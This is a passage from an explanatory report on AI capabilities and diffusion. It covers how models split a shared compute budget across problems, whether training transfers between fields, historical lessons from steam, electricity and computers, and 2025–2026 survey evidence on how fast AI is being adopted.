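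Other findings are harder to dismiss. Without tools, every model did worse on the last problem in the list than on the first, at both budgets. The order was random, so the last problems were no harder on average. With the smaller budget, the first problem took between 21 and 53 per cent of the output that the researchers could assign to a problem, compared with an equal share of 17 per cent. The models apparently allocated output by the order of the problems rather than by what each was worth. Longer prompts do not seem to be the cause, because when Wang and colleagues showed two models all six problems but asked for only one answer, the models' scores fell by only about one percentage point on average.

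The models' mistakes changed with the size of the budget. In the version with tools, Wang and colleagues examined the problems that a model failed to solve but would have solved if it had divided its budget in the best way. With 20 per cent of the normal budget, the most common cause for four of the six models was that they had used the budget on other problems. This accounted for 95 per cent of cases for Hy-3, a model from the Chinese company Tencent. With 80 per cent, the most common cause for four models was that they stopped after making some progress on problems they had solved when given each one alone.

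Wang and colleagues tested a simple rule that required three of the models to look at every problem once before working further on any problem. The rule improved all three models' results in programming, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from solving 2.60 problems to 4.10, but it sometimes worsened results in mathematics and abstract reasoning. The researchers suggest that a quick test of a program shows whether more work will help, while a quick look at a mathematical problem often does not.

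General capability did not predict how well a model divided its budget. Pairs of models with nearly the same ECI differed in gap size about as much as pairs with less similar ECIs, though a moderate relationship would be easy to miss with only six models. The results still show that a model can have a resource it is able to move between tasks and allocate it badly. Adding up a system's scores on separate tasks will overestimate what it does when the tasks compete.

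### Whether training in one field helps in another

If what a model learns in one field also works in another, it can improve in both without moving compute between them. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out such a benefit on average over all possible problems, but real problems often share structure. Experiments are needed to measure how much they share.

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* describes two possibilities. If general intelligence is compact, one efficient method works across the problems that arise in the real world, and a system that gets better at prediction in one field gets better in many. If it is an ensemble, a general system combines many narrow methods and has to learn each field more or less separately. The essay, which is presented as exploratory, relies on evidence from the human brain. Damage to one region can leave people unable to recognise faces although they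 still recognise objects, and a rare condition has the reverse effect, which suggests that the brain has specialised parts. But in people born blind, the part that normally handles vision can take over other work, such as reading braille, which suggests that a common learning method builds many of these parts.

Some AI systems have abilities that carry over to other tasks, and some do not. Epoch AI contrasts AlphaGo, which beat the best Go players but could do nothing else, with early large language models, which were trained only to predict text and overtook specialised programs at many language tasks. Text prediction transferred so well partly because the text covered nearly every subject. It is less clear how additional training in one subject affects a model's abilities in others.

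The best test is to train otherwise similar models with and without the extra subject. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues did this with program code in 2024, using models that were small for the time. Compared with training on text alone, their best mixture of text and code raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by about 8 per cent and on general knowledge by about 4 per cent. Some of the benefit therefore carried over to other domains, but the gain in coding itself was many times larger.

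How much training in mathematics improves other abilities seems to depend as much on the training method as on the subject. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 models trained to reason, and found that many with large gains in mathematics gained little in other fields. They then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. When it learnt by imitating worked solutions, it lost some of its ability at non-reasoning tasks. When it learnt by reinforcement, trying its own solutions and receiving a reward for correct answers, it kept those abilities and improved at other kinds of reasoning. This is good evidence that the subject alone does not determine transfer, but it comes from one family of fairly small models, and the largest systems of 2026 may behave differently.

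Correlations between benchmarks cannot replace such experiments. If models that are good at mathematics are also good at law, the cause could be transfer, or their developers could have bought good training material for both. Developers' spending is more informative. Epoch AI considers their heavy investment in specialised practice tasks for particular industries stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness is. If training in mathematics reliably made models good at law and accounting, developers would have less reason to pay for separate practice in those fields. They might still pay for it if transfer were strong but incomplete, because the last few points of accuracy can decide whether a customer buys the product.

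If transfer is strong, a developer could improve a system in fields it had never trained on, including those where practice material is scarce or answers can't be checked automatically. If transfer is weak, systems could still become very broad, but the developer would have to pay for each improvement separately. Epoch expects that capabilities would then keep improving in all fields only as long as growth and investment covered the cost.

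## How earlier general-purpose technologies spread

People keep investing in a general-purpose technology only while they expect a return. Steam, electricity and computers all paid off eventually, but they took decades to clearly raise productivity, the amount an economy produces from given inputs.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the usual definition of a general-purpose technology in 1995. As Jovanovic and Rousseau restate it, such a technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps getting better and cheaper, and leads its users to invent new things, as the electric motor led toolmakers to build portable drills. A vaccine may save millions of lives and still not qualify, because most industries can't use it to invent anything.

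All three properties delay the gains. If a technology is useful nearly everywhere, thousands of different businesses each have to work out how to use it. If it keeps improving, buyers have a reason to wait for a better version. Inventions that build on the technology take longest, because few people design tools for a machine that hardly anyone owns, and customers hesitate to buy one with few tools.

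The definition of a general-purpose technology is loose enough to include many technologies. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) note that other scholars' lists include the waterwheel, lasers and the factory system. They doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

### Electricity in factories

A typical factory in 1880 had one steam engine or waterwheel, which turned long metal shafts hanging from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the power to shorter shafts and then to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. All the shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole floor. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work would have gone faster in another order.

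Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts. In the 1890s some moved to group drive, in which a separate motor turned a short shaft for each group of machines. One department could then stop while the others kept working, and a factory typically burned 20 to 25 per cent less coal. But fuel for power made up at most about 3 per cent of production costs, so burning less coal cut total costs by less than 1 per cent.

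The larger gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Owners had to buy five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, but they could now arrange the machines in the order of the work. Removing the overhead shafts made room for cranes and skylights, and walls no longer had to support the shafting. Firms built lighter, single-storey factories in which materials moved steadily from one end to the other. In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker summarised reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. Enthusiasts probably supplied many of those reports, but the reported gains are far larger than any saving on coal.

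The table uses Devine's figures for American manufacturing. The two productivity columns are indices that start at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | Just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919 the electric share more than doubled, but output per hour rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next ten years it rose by 72 per cent. Total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together, accelerated even more sharply. David and Wright estimate that in American manufacturing it grew by 0.2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929.

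Much of the delay arose because unit drive was most profitable in a new building, and few owners would scrap a usable one to install it. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines to take a motor, and regional electricity companies began supplying cheap power only after about 1914. One shoe factory in Maine was still using electric motors to turn its line shafts in the early 1960s.

David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and a change in the labour market. Thirteen of the 14 main industry groups sped up in the 1920s, which suggests a shared cause, and capital productivity rose most where firms had electrified most. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, so employers had a new reason to choose workers carefully and keep them.

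Electric power had weaker effects outside the United States. In Britain, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 1.9 per cent a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6 per cent before the First World War. By the end of the 1930s British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones, so the extent of electrification can't explain the difference in growth between the two countries. In Japan, growth rose from 2.2 to 4.3 per cent a year in the 1920s. Japan relied wholly on borrowed technology, yet by 1930 its factories had moved further towards electric power than America's, partly because a small workshop could afford an electric motor but not a steam engine.

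### Steam and computers

Steam took longer still to spread. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) shows that steam did not match water power in Britain until 1830. Early engines burned so much coal that waterwheels stayed cheaper for many purposes. High-pressure engines, which needed better boilers, cut the coal needed for a given amount of power from 12.5 pounds with Watt's design to 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century.

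Crafts estimates that steam added 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity from 1800 to 1830, and 0.38 points from 1850 to 1870. Railways supplied 0.26 of those 0.38 points, so most of steam's contribution at its peak came from an invention that depended on it. The estimates omit indirect benefits, such as those from larger industrial towns, but Crafts thinks these too came mainly after 1850.

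In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David (1989) replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of electric dynamos. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) added that 1900 was as long after Edison's first power station as 1990 was after the first microprocessor. Factory electrification did not reach the halfway mark until about two decades after 1900.

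Computers were also less common in 1990 than they seemed. In 1979, computers and other office machines provided only 1.5 per cent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment. Many firms then added personal computers to the old system, much as factories had done with group drive. David and Wright describe offices where the new machines served mainly as terminals for the existing mainframe and the way people worked changed little.

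Between 1991–1995 and 1996–2001, American labour productivity growth rose from 1.54 to 2.43 per cent a year. According to figures Crafts reports, the contribution of information and communications technology rose from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points, enough to account for the whole acceleration. This only partly resolved Solow's paradox, because over two-fifths of the 1.79 points came from making the equipment more efficiently rather than from businesses using more of it. Productivity growth also slowed again in the mid-2000s, although computers kept spreading.

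Crafts suspects that people had expected too much of the technology. He estimates that even from 1974 to 1990 it added 0.68 points a year, well above steam's best period. Part of that lead comes from how American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but the adjustment is too small to explain all of it.

The table sets the three cases side by side.

| Technology | Starting point | Half adoption | Clear productivity gain | Delay |
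|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | Soon after 1830 (46% of power that year) | 1850–70 | 80 to 100 years |
| Electricity in American factories | First sale of electric power, 1882 | Shortly before 1919 | 1919–29 | About 40 years |
| Computers in the United States | Microprocessor, 1970 | No clear equivalent | 1996–2001 | About 25 years |

The halfway point in electricity's spread is easy to date because electricity replaced steam at one job, but computers do many jobs that no single machine did before, so there is no obvious total against which to measure their share.

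### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may come from how the statistics are compiled. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson note that a firm adopting a general-purpose technology has to retrain its staff and redesign its work. National accounts treat a new machine as an investment but largely miss spending on retraining and redesign, so the firm seems to produce less with the same labour. Later these changes increase output, but the accounts show little of the investment that produced the increase.

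Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and reorganise the business instead. This work is worth as much as the goods they would have made. In the third year all 100 workers make goods, and the firm produces 110 units.

| Year | Making goods | Reorganising | Units made | Measured output per worker | Output per worker with reorganisation counted |
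|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 110 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent and then rises by 22 per cent, which gives the graph its J shape. When the reorganisation is counted, productivity never falls and later rises by only 10 per cent. Even that 10 per cent overstates the gain in efficiency, because some of the extra output is the return on two years of hidden investment.

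Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that each dollar of visible spending on computers was associated with considerably more than a dollar of a company's stock market value, and they used the difference to estimate the hidden investment. They calculated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure once they counted the hidden investment associated with computer hardware and software. This method would overestimate the hidden investment if investors also valued companies highly for having few competitors.

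The J-curve can't fully explain the slow growth during electrification. Many factories had not begun to reorganise before 1919, so their slow growth was mostly real. The idea is also easy to misuse, since anyone can say a disappointing technology is at the bottom of its curve. To test that claim, economists would need to find evidence of firms' hidden investment before the gains arrived.

### Spread between countries

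Most countries get new technologies from abroad. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separated when a technology arrived in a country from its depth of use, meaning how intensively the country used it. The study covered 25 technologies in 139 countries and compared curves of each country's use over time, relative to the size of its economy. A country that gets telephones 20 years after the leader but eventually has as many lines for its income has the same curve, shifted to the right. A country that gets telephones on time but settles at half as many lines has a lower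 curve. The average delay was 42 years, and the average depth of use outside the West was 47 per cent of the Western level.

Poorer countries came to receive new technologies almost as soon as rich ones, but the gap in how much they used them was wider for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In a simulation of Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in the spread of technology account for 75 per cent of the widening of this income gap. Late arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century and lower use in the twentieth. The study does not address why poorer countries use technologies less.

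An earlier study seems to contradict this. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by about 4 per cent a year. Both findings can be true because a late start matters less as a technology ages. The gap between countries' telephone use, for example, can shrink for decades and still end up wider than the gap in steamship use did.

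The pattern may now be changing. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, added recent digital and energy technologies, for a total of 31. The average delay fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000, and depth of use has begun to converge across countries for the newest group. Some of this drop could be an artefact, because nobody can yet observe a 50-year delay for something invented in 2005. The convergence is also recent, and poorer countries' use of the older technologies could have looked promising at the same age.

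### Ding's argument about national power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country pulls ahead by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy. A more common view of economic history is that countries pull ahead by inventing and dominating the most exciting new industries. Ding thinks spreading a technology depends above all on training large numbers of ordinary engineers, and less on a few brilliant laboratories.

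Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the first, he attributes Britain's lead to the spread of machinery through many trades rather than to its cotton industry. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by using machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another. In the third, Japan won large shares of the markets for memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, while the United States used computers more widely and kept its lead.

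The history of electrification gives Ding's argument some support. Japan gained a great deal from a technology it had not invented. David and Wright think American factories benefited from a growing supply of high-school graduates, who could learn new routines quickly, while Britain let its apprenticeships decline without replacing them. That may help explain why the two countries electrified to a similar extent with such different results. The difference in results also means that counting the factories with a technology is too crude a measure of diffusion for Ding's purpose.

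Other explanations are hard to rule out. The United States had a huge home market and escaped damage in the First World War, and Japan's growth slowed after its property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s. In the third case, computing, the United States also led in much of the invention, so it is hard to separate the effects of invention from those of diffusion. Ding's choice of technologies also matters, because a historian who knows which country won can look for a technology that fits. Steam, for example, would have been a poor explanation for Britain's early lead, since Crafts finds that it contributed almost nothing before 1830.

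Another objection concerns power rather than growth. A country that makes something its rivals can't replace, such as the most advanced computer chips, can refuse to sell it to them. The technology's spread abroad then depends partly on that country's permission, so dominating a single industry matters more than Ding's argument allows.

### Inference from three cases

The apparent trend toward shorter delays in the table of steam, electricity and computers depends on the start date chosen for each technology, and no rule determines which version of an invention counts as the beginning. If computers are dated from the first commercial machines of the early 1950s, their delay is about 45 years, slightly longer than electricity's. Dating steam from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 would add more than half a century to its delay.

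Economists also picked these technologies because they succeeded. A fair estimate of how often promising technologies transform an economy would have to include those that disappointed. In the 1950s many people expected nuclear power to drive ships, aircraft and whole industries, but it has had few large uses beyond generating electricity and propelling warships. The cross-country studies partly avoid this problem by covering many more technologies, but several of those, such as spinning machinery, served a single industry and provide little evidence about general-purpose ones.

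David and Wright, who did much to popularize the comparison between dynamos and computers, warn against using it as a forecast. Electricity's slow start was a good reason not to give up on computers in 1990, but it could not show whether or when productivity would surge, because that depended on investments and public policies that nobody had yet decided on.

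## How fast AI is spreading and whether AGI would spread differently

Surveys of current AI use are better evidence of how AI spreads than the history of dynamos, but their results differ. By 2026, almost two-thirds of American adults used AI, while only about a quarter of American firms did. The surveys count different things, and few measure how much work AI does.

### People and firms

Since August 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI, the kind that produces text, pictures or program code. According to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the share who use it rose from 45 to 62 per cent by May 2026, and the share of workers who use it for their jobs rose from 33 to 45 per cent.

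By comparison, the internet reached 20 per cent of people after two years and the personal computer took three, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, measure from each technology's first mass-market product. They find that AI has spread faster than the personal computer at work, and by a wider margin when they include use at home. In VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*, they attribute the faster spread at home to portability and cost. A family in the 1980s had to buy an expensive machine, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. The comparison is sound as a count of users, but trying a chatbot is a much smaller commitment than buying a computer.

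Microsoft's diffusion report for the second half of 2025 estimated that about one person in six worldwide used generative AI. Its figure for working-age Americans was 28 per cent. This is far below the survey results, partly because Microsoft starts from records of product use rather than people's answers.

The main source on AI use by American firms is a Census Bureau survey sent to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces how its question has changed. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. It now asks about "any of its business functions", so a bakery that uses AI only to write advertisements can answer yes. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share saying yes was around 12 per cent in September 2025 under the old wording and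 around 30 per cent in February 2026 under the new one. Because the wording changed, it is unclear how much of that increase came from more firms using AI.

Results from the old question, released on 20 November 2025, also led Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* to conclude wrongly that business adoption had stalled. Under the new question, use has risen fairly steadily, from 17.3 per cent of firms in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau changed the wording again after an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The first two results with the new wording were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, so the change has made little visible difference.

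Firms have predicted their own adoption of AI well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the turn of the year and that 22 per cent expected to be using it six months later. The share was 21.5 per cent in one July survey and 21.8 per cent in the other. If it kept rising at the pace of the past year, half of all firms would use AI by late 2029. AI would then have spread much faster than electricity did through American factories, although a firm counts as a user here even if one employee asks a chatbot one question.

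### Why the figures differ

A Federal Reserve (2026) note, summarised by TechInformed, compared three surveys from late 2025. They found that about 18 per cent of firms used AI, about 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for work, and 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

All three can be roughly right, because most firms are small and large firms are more likely to adopt AI. For example, an economy might have one firm of 910 workers and nine firms of ten workers each. Only the large firm uses AI, and 40 per cent of its staff use it for 5 per cent of their hours. Then 10 per cent of firms have adopted AI, 91 per cent of workers work for a firm that has adopted it, 36 per cent of workers use it, and they use it for under 2 per cent of the whole workforce's hours.

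The Federal Reserve's economists also point to differences in how questions are worded and in what respondents know. A manager who fills in the Census form may not realise that staff use chatbots. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that 19 per cent of workers at small businesses said adoption was driven mostly by employees experimenting on their own, while 11 per cent credited direction from the organisation. Results also depend on how often people must use AI to be counted. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which half of employees used AI at work at some point in the year, but 28 per cent did so daily or weekly.

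### Depth of use

Bick and his colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". They showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which tasks they did and which they regularly used AI to help with. In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least one worker in five used AI. But the share of workers using AI for a task they did exceeded half in fewer than 3 per cent of tasks, and never exceeded 70 per cent.

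The time saved is correspondingly small. Users reported saving 5.4 per cent of their working hours, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*. In late 2024, 27 per cent of workers used generative AI in a given week, so the saving across all workers was about 1.4 per cent of hours. That saving has grown since, but users may overestimate it, and not all of the time goes into more work. In the small-business survey, 28 per cent of users said they used AI to avoid overtime or extra hours.

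Executives see even less effect. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected an average productivity gain of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a per cent a year. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, so they may be poor judges of what it can do.

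Anthropic's Economic Index uses data from conversations with the company's Claude models rather than surveys. In September 2025 it found that in 77 per cent of business use through Claude's programming interface, users handed over a task rather than working on it jointly with Claude. Those customers had already built Claude into their own software. Among small-business users of AI, only 6 per cent said they used AI to automate work with minimal human involvement.

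### More code, few more releases

AI has advanced furthest in programming, and even there much of the gain is lost before it reaches customers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents supervised by a developer; and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

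Developers tend to adopt a tool when they are about to be busy, which would make any tool look effective. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, who had also submitted work on the matching date. Using the earlier year also kept out people who were secretly using AI. They compared how much output changed for the two developers in each pair 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. In the table, a "commit" is a saved set of related changes, a "pull request" is a request for colleagues to review and accept changes, and a "release" is a packaged version for users. The totals come from unrounded figures.

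| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | No estimate | about +30% |

The widely quoted gains of 180 per cent in commits and 30 per cent in releases come from the last column, which adds estimates for different groups of developers. No single group showed both gains. The total for releases also excludes autonomous agents, because they cannot issue releases themselves. Without those agents, the total for commits is 145 per cent, still far above the 30 per cent for releases.

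The 180 per cent is an average of individual percentages, so someone who went from one commit a week to three counts as much as a professional who makes hundreds. Among the most active quarter of developers, the three gains add up to only about 90 per cent. The estimate for releases covers far fewer people, because most developers had issued none beforehand. It was 29 per cent for Claude Code but close to zero for the two other supervised tools.

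Busy periods do not seem to explain the gains. When the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a popular tool without AI, they found a lasting rise in commits of only 23 per cent, and Docker may have caused some of that. They also found that the number of new apps on four marketplaces had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps had not. Either many of the additional apps were poor or customers had not found them yet. The study leaves out software that companies write for internal use, and everyone in it had adopted the tools by the end of 2025, so it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

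### The slowest step

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A value below 1 means the two inputs are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

Suppose that 1 per cent more code initially raises the output of the next stage by half a per cent, and that the effort spent on review stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between code and review is 0.25, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent, ten times as much code raises it by 26 per cent, and unlimited code raises it by hardly any more. In practice developers can move time from writing to reviewing, which raises this limit somewhat but doesn't remove the need for someone to review the code.

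The economist Charles Jones has a similar formula for the whole economy, which Demirer and colleagues quote. If machines fully automate tasks that account for a share *s* of spending, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. A machine that took over 51 per cent of all work, measured this way, would meet OpenAI's definition of AGI but could at most roughly double output. The limit rises to ten times at 90 per cent and disappears only when no essential task needs a person. Similarly, in the model of programming, people stop being a bottleneck at any stage where AI's work no longer needs review.

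### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* gives the fullest argument that AI will spread slowly. It distinguishes between inventing a method, building products that use it, and adopting those products. Laboratories can speed up invention, but the rate of adoption still depends on organizations such as hospitals and banks.

Safety is one reason adoption can be slow. Where mistakes could have serious consequences, organisations wait for evidence that a system works in their own conditions, and regulators often require it. Bick and his colleagues found signs of this caution. A common measure based on job content predicts that 61 per cent of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8 per cent do. They note that adoption also falls short of predictions for prescribing treatments and checking documents for compliance, where privacy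 rules and the consequences of errors matter most.

Narayanan and Kapoor also stress reorganisation. American factories took decades to reorganise after the first electric motors. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI adoption in Europe and the United States is correlated with how firms manage people and whether they encourage staff to use AI. Well-managed firms may adopt every technology sooner, so the correlation doesn't prove that management causes the difference in adoption.

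Finally, much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. An experienced clerk knows which customer always pays late and which rule the tax office never enforces. An AI system can learn these things only by working in the organisation, and safety concerns limit how much work it may do there.

### The case for fast diffusion

Gubrud pointed out in 1997 that software able to stand in for a trained person would only have to be copied. In December 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly argued that slow diffusion is an excuse for the models' lack of abilities. He said a system that really worked like a human employee would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read a company's files and messages within minutes and share what other copies had learnt. Employers would also avoid the risk they take with each new recruit, since every copy of a proven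 system would be equally good.

On this view, electricity is a misleading precedent. Factories had to be redesigned before electric motors could do a better job than steam engines, but a machine that does a worker's job can use the same computer, forms and meetings. Early motors that turned the old shafts brought only small savings because they saved only coal, a minor cost for a factory. Wages are a far larger expense in most businesses, so replacing workers one by one could save a lot of money even if the best results still required a redesign.

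AGI could also do much of the work of adoption, such as connecting old databases, interviewing staff about unwritten rules, and rewriting procedures. Bick and his colleagues find that people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, which suggests that learning to use it takes effort. A system that could teach its users, or needed no skill from them, would remove much of that effort. Someone would still have to give the system access to the databases and the authority to change the procedures.

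The table compares what each argument implies about the causes of past delays.

| Cause of delay | Case for fast diffusion | Case for slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganising work | Mostly disappears, because the system fits jobs designed for people | Remains, because the largest gains need new ways of working |
| Developing tools around the technology | Mostly disappears, because AGI can write them | Shrinks, but users still have to test and choose them |
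| Tacit knowledge | Shrinks, because copies share what they learn | Remains until organisations let the system do real work |
| Chips and electricity supply | Remains | Remains |
| Evidence of safety | Shrinks where results come quickly | Remains wherever mistakes are serious |
| Liability and trust | Remains in some jobs, though competition weakens it | Remains, because people and institutions change slowly |

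Copying a program costs almost nothing, but each running copy needs computing power. A company that wants a million digital workers needs chips and electricity to run them, and power stations take years to build. American factories had a similar wait for regional power companies to supply cheap electricity. AGI might design better chips or find cheaper ways to run itself, but new power stations would still take time to build.

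Safety testing causes delay partly because it takes many cases to show that failures are rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails in fewer than one case in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 cases without a failure. Thousands of copies of the system can process 30,000 insurance claims in a day, but more copies can't shorten a test of whether patients are alive five years after treatment. Liability is harder to speed up than either kind of test, because courts and legislatures decide who pays for a machine's mistakes, and they work at their own pace.

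Today's shallow use of AI is consistent with both sides' views, since it could result from the limits of the models or from slow organisations. Evidence from programming partly favours the first explanation. People who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release had been using it for months when Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, and their gain in commits then rose sharply. The low use among medical secretaries favours the second explanation, since they do much the same kind of paperwork as other office staff who use AI far more. Fast diffusion in programming would therefore be weak evidence about how fast AI will spread in hospitals.

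### Ability and effect

Under a definition of AGI based on ability, like those in the AI Impacts survey, a system could qualify long before its effects appear, so flat productivity statistics do not rule out that AGI has arrived. A system meets a definition based on effects, like METR's description of transformative AI, only once society has changed. Whether a system could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter before it has any effects depends on the meaning of "outperform". If the word means that a system could outperform people when given the work, a machine could be AGI while unused in a laboratory.

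If AGI would spread quickly, a claim to have built it is easier to test, even under a definition based on ability. Suppose a company announced a system that could do most jobs, and nine in ten executives still reported no effect several years later. Either the system could not do those jobs, or the remaining obstacles to adoption were stronger than the argument for fast diffusion implies. Interviews with firms that had tried the system could help show whether they dropped it because it kept making mistakes or were still waiting for something like an insurer's approval.
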